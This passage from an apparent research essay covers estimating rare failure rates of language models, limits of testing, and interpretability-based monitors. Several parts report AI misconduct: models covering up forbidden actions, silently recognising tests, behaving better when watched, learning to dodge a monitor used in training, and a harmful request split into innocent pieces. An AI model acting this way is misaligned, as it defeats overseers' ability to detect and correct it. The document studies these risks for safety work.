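Eshra and colleagues keep the model fixed and search over prompts instead, using subset simulation, a method from structural engineering. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 10% that produce the most severe responses. They then make small random changes to these prompts to get 900 new ones whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat the process until enough responses pass the threshold. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, three rounds reach a region with a probability of one in a thousand.

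For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the threshold was a response of 20,000 tokens. The cut-off for the longest tenth of responses rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the prompts in the last set passed 20,000, so the estimated probability was a third of one in a thousand, or 3.35 in 10,000. The estimate required 3,700 queries but no access to the weights. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of its longest responses, the model used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

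Each further tenfold drop in probability requires only 900 more queries, so in principle about 8,200 would be enough for a one-in-a-billion event. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range covered by four cases in which they checked their estimates against direct sampling and found good agreement, so they don't claim it for events this rare. They tested the frontier models only for excessively long responses, and length is much easier to measure than harm. The prompts were strings of 40 tokens chosen by a random process, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones.

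### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

Jones and colleagues, who compared the size of safety tests with the scale of public use, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test set. Each query gets a score based on the probability p of a bad response:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit this line to the top scores and extend it, in their main example to a deployment 100 times as large as the test set.

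Suppose one query in 100 has a risk above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above one in 10,000. On the straight line, each further factor of ten in rarity divides −ln p by 1.5, where p is the risk. One query in 100,000 would then have a risk above 1.7%, and one in a million a risk above 6.5%. So the forecast can warn of serious failures when the test would probably have produced none. Jones's team used the probability of one handwritten harmful answer as an easier-to-compute substitute for the probability of any harmful answer. The importance-sampling method can now estimate the latter directly.

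In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain two ways the forecast can fail. The tail may curve instead of following the line, or real use may include a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

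Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version typically cut it by a factor of 3.3. The idea is promising for failures that resemble common ones, but they accept that no forecaster can predict risks on rare inputs if the scores on common inputs carry little information about those risks.

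A question hidden in a block of code is that kind of input if it doesn't affect any of the other scores. The search over prompts would also fail on the 30-feature neuron, which gives no signal to guide it. Importance sampling estimates the risk of requests that someone has already chosen. These methods are much better than plain sampling when danger builds up gradually, but otherwise they are no better.

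### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Other industries ran into this limit long ago. Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that commercial aviation aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. By the rule of three, confirming that rate through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

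The software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the problem for computer programs in 1993. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the tester began with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. For a longer period T the chance is roughly

t / (t + T)

After a million test conversations without a dangerous event, the same formula gives about a one in a thousand chance of getting through the next billion without one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a feasible amount of testing can leave an engineer confident of extremely high reliability only if the engineer was already nearly that confident before testing.

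An abstraction could supply some of that initial confidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the safety argument built on it is sound, in which case the dangerous event never happens. How much confidence a million clean tests should add depends on the failure rate the developer expects if the argument is wrong. If that rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, a wrong argument would be extremely unlikely to pass every test, so the clean tests raise confidence in the argument to about 99.9999%. If the rate would be one in a billion, a million clean tests are almost certain whether or not the argument is sound. Confidence then stays at about 50%, and the chance of at least one dangerous event in a billion uses is about 32%.

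The second case seems more accurate when the developer left out a component because it almost never acts. Tests are good at exposing badly wrong arguments, but we can't use them to distinguish a sound argument from one with a single rare exception.

Navaie warns against copying aviation's figure as a target for AI, because nobody has comparable accident data or a fixed list of ways a model can fail, and the systems keep changing. A model might also behave better when it detects a test. As in aviation, though, more severe and less reversible failures call for stronger evidence.

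### How developers use interpretability in late 2026

Developers largely no longer wait for complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into components. The team now spends most of its effort on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still studies the basic science of how models think and generalise.

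Models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases where Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

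Some of these tools translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The team confirmed its case studies with independent methods.

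That confirmation matters because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions. As with any flexible abstraction map, the two copies could in principle end up using a misleading code in common. The descriptions also don't predict what the model will do on another message, so they can't bound p. They are better suited to the recognition claim, or to finding a problem to examine with other methods.

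Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In the region-of-validity argument, such a monitor can reduce the outside term but can't make it small enough on its own. If a monitor that reads text misses 1% of dangerous answers, and one that reads activations catches half of those, the combined miss rate is 0.5%. That helps, but the safety claim still depends mainly on the text monitor. The developer also has to measure the second monitor on answers that the first one missed, since it may catch a much larger share of easy cases.

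Other organisations have reached similar positions. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. Barez and colleagues likewise consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

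### When an abstraction expires

Even a sound safety argument applies to one set of weights in one setting, and developers keep changing both. Critics of mechanistic approaches to safety object that this makes the arguments too fragile to rely on. For example, a monitor might detect harmful plans from a model's activations. If the developer then gives the model a file for its notes, the plan may be stored in the file while the activations at each step look harmless. A new architecture could also make the tools obsolete, as happened to some methods for recurrent networks when transformers replaced those networks.

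An abstraction can fail when the process that produces a system changes. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a programmable chip that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the chip were essential even though no wire connected them to the path from input to output, because they influenced their neighbours electromagnetically. A wiring diagram is an excellent abstraction of chips designed by people, but anyone relying on one for this chip would have concluded that essential parts were unnecessary.

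The natural reply is that a developer can check the abstraction again after each change. The old result does carry over to some extent. If the retrained network gives a different verdict from the old one on a share δ′ of messages, then

new p ≤ q + δ + δ′

But a retraining that changes only one verdict in 10,000 adds 100 in a million to the limit, and a small δ′ is as hard to establish by sampling as a small δ. Rerunning a proof on the new weights is more attractive, since the developer has already written the verifier, and it would show whether the explanation still supports the guarantee. The proof could often fail, though, since the explanation that Wu and colleagues tested on group-operation networks gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of them. Those networks were trained from scratch, so a lightly retrained model might do better.

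Rechecking is less trustworthy if the developer has used the monitor during training. If training penalises the model for setting off the alarm, the model may learn to avoid the alarm while keeping the behaviour it is meant to detect. The monitor's results would then improve even though the behaviour remained. The developer needs a separate test that was not used in training.

A change of setting is easier to notice if the argument specifies the exact weights and expected inputs it covers, the tools the model can use and the event the claim rules out. The monitor on the edge of R can then also detect a change in the inputs. If it normally flags 1% of messages and starts to flag 10%, the old limit no longer applies.

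This doesn't help when every message stays inside R and the harm comes from a combination. Someone could ask for a poison recipe in twenty innocent-looking pieces, or have one model do the difficult but harmless steps and a less careful model do the rest. To cover such cases, the developer has to define the dangerous event for the whole conversation or the whole system of models and tools, and the abstraction has to describe that system as well as the network.
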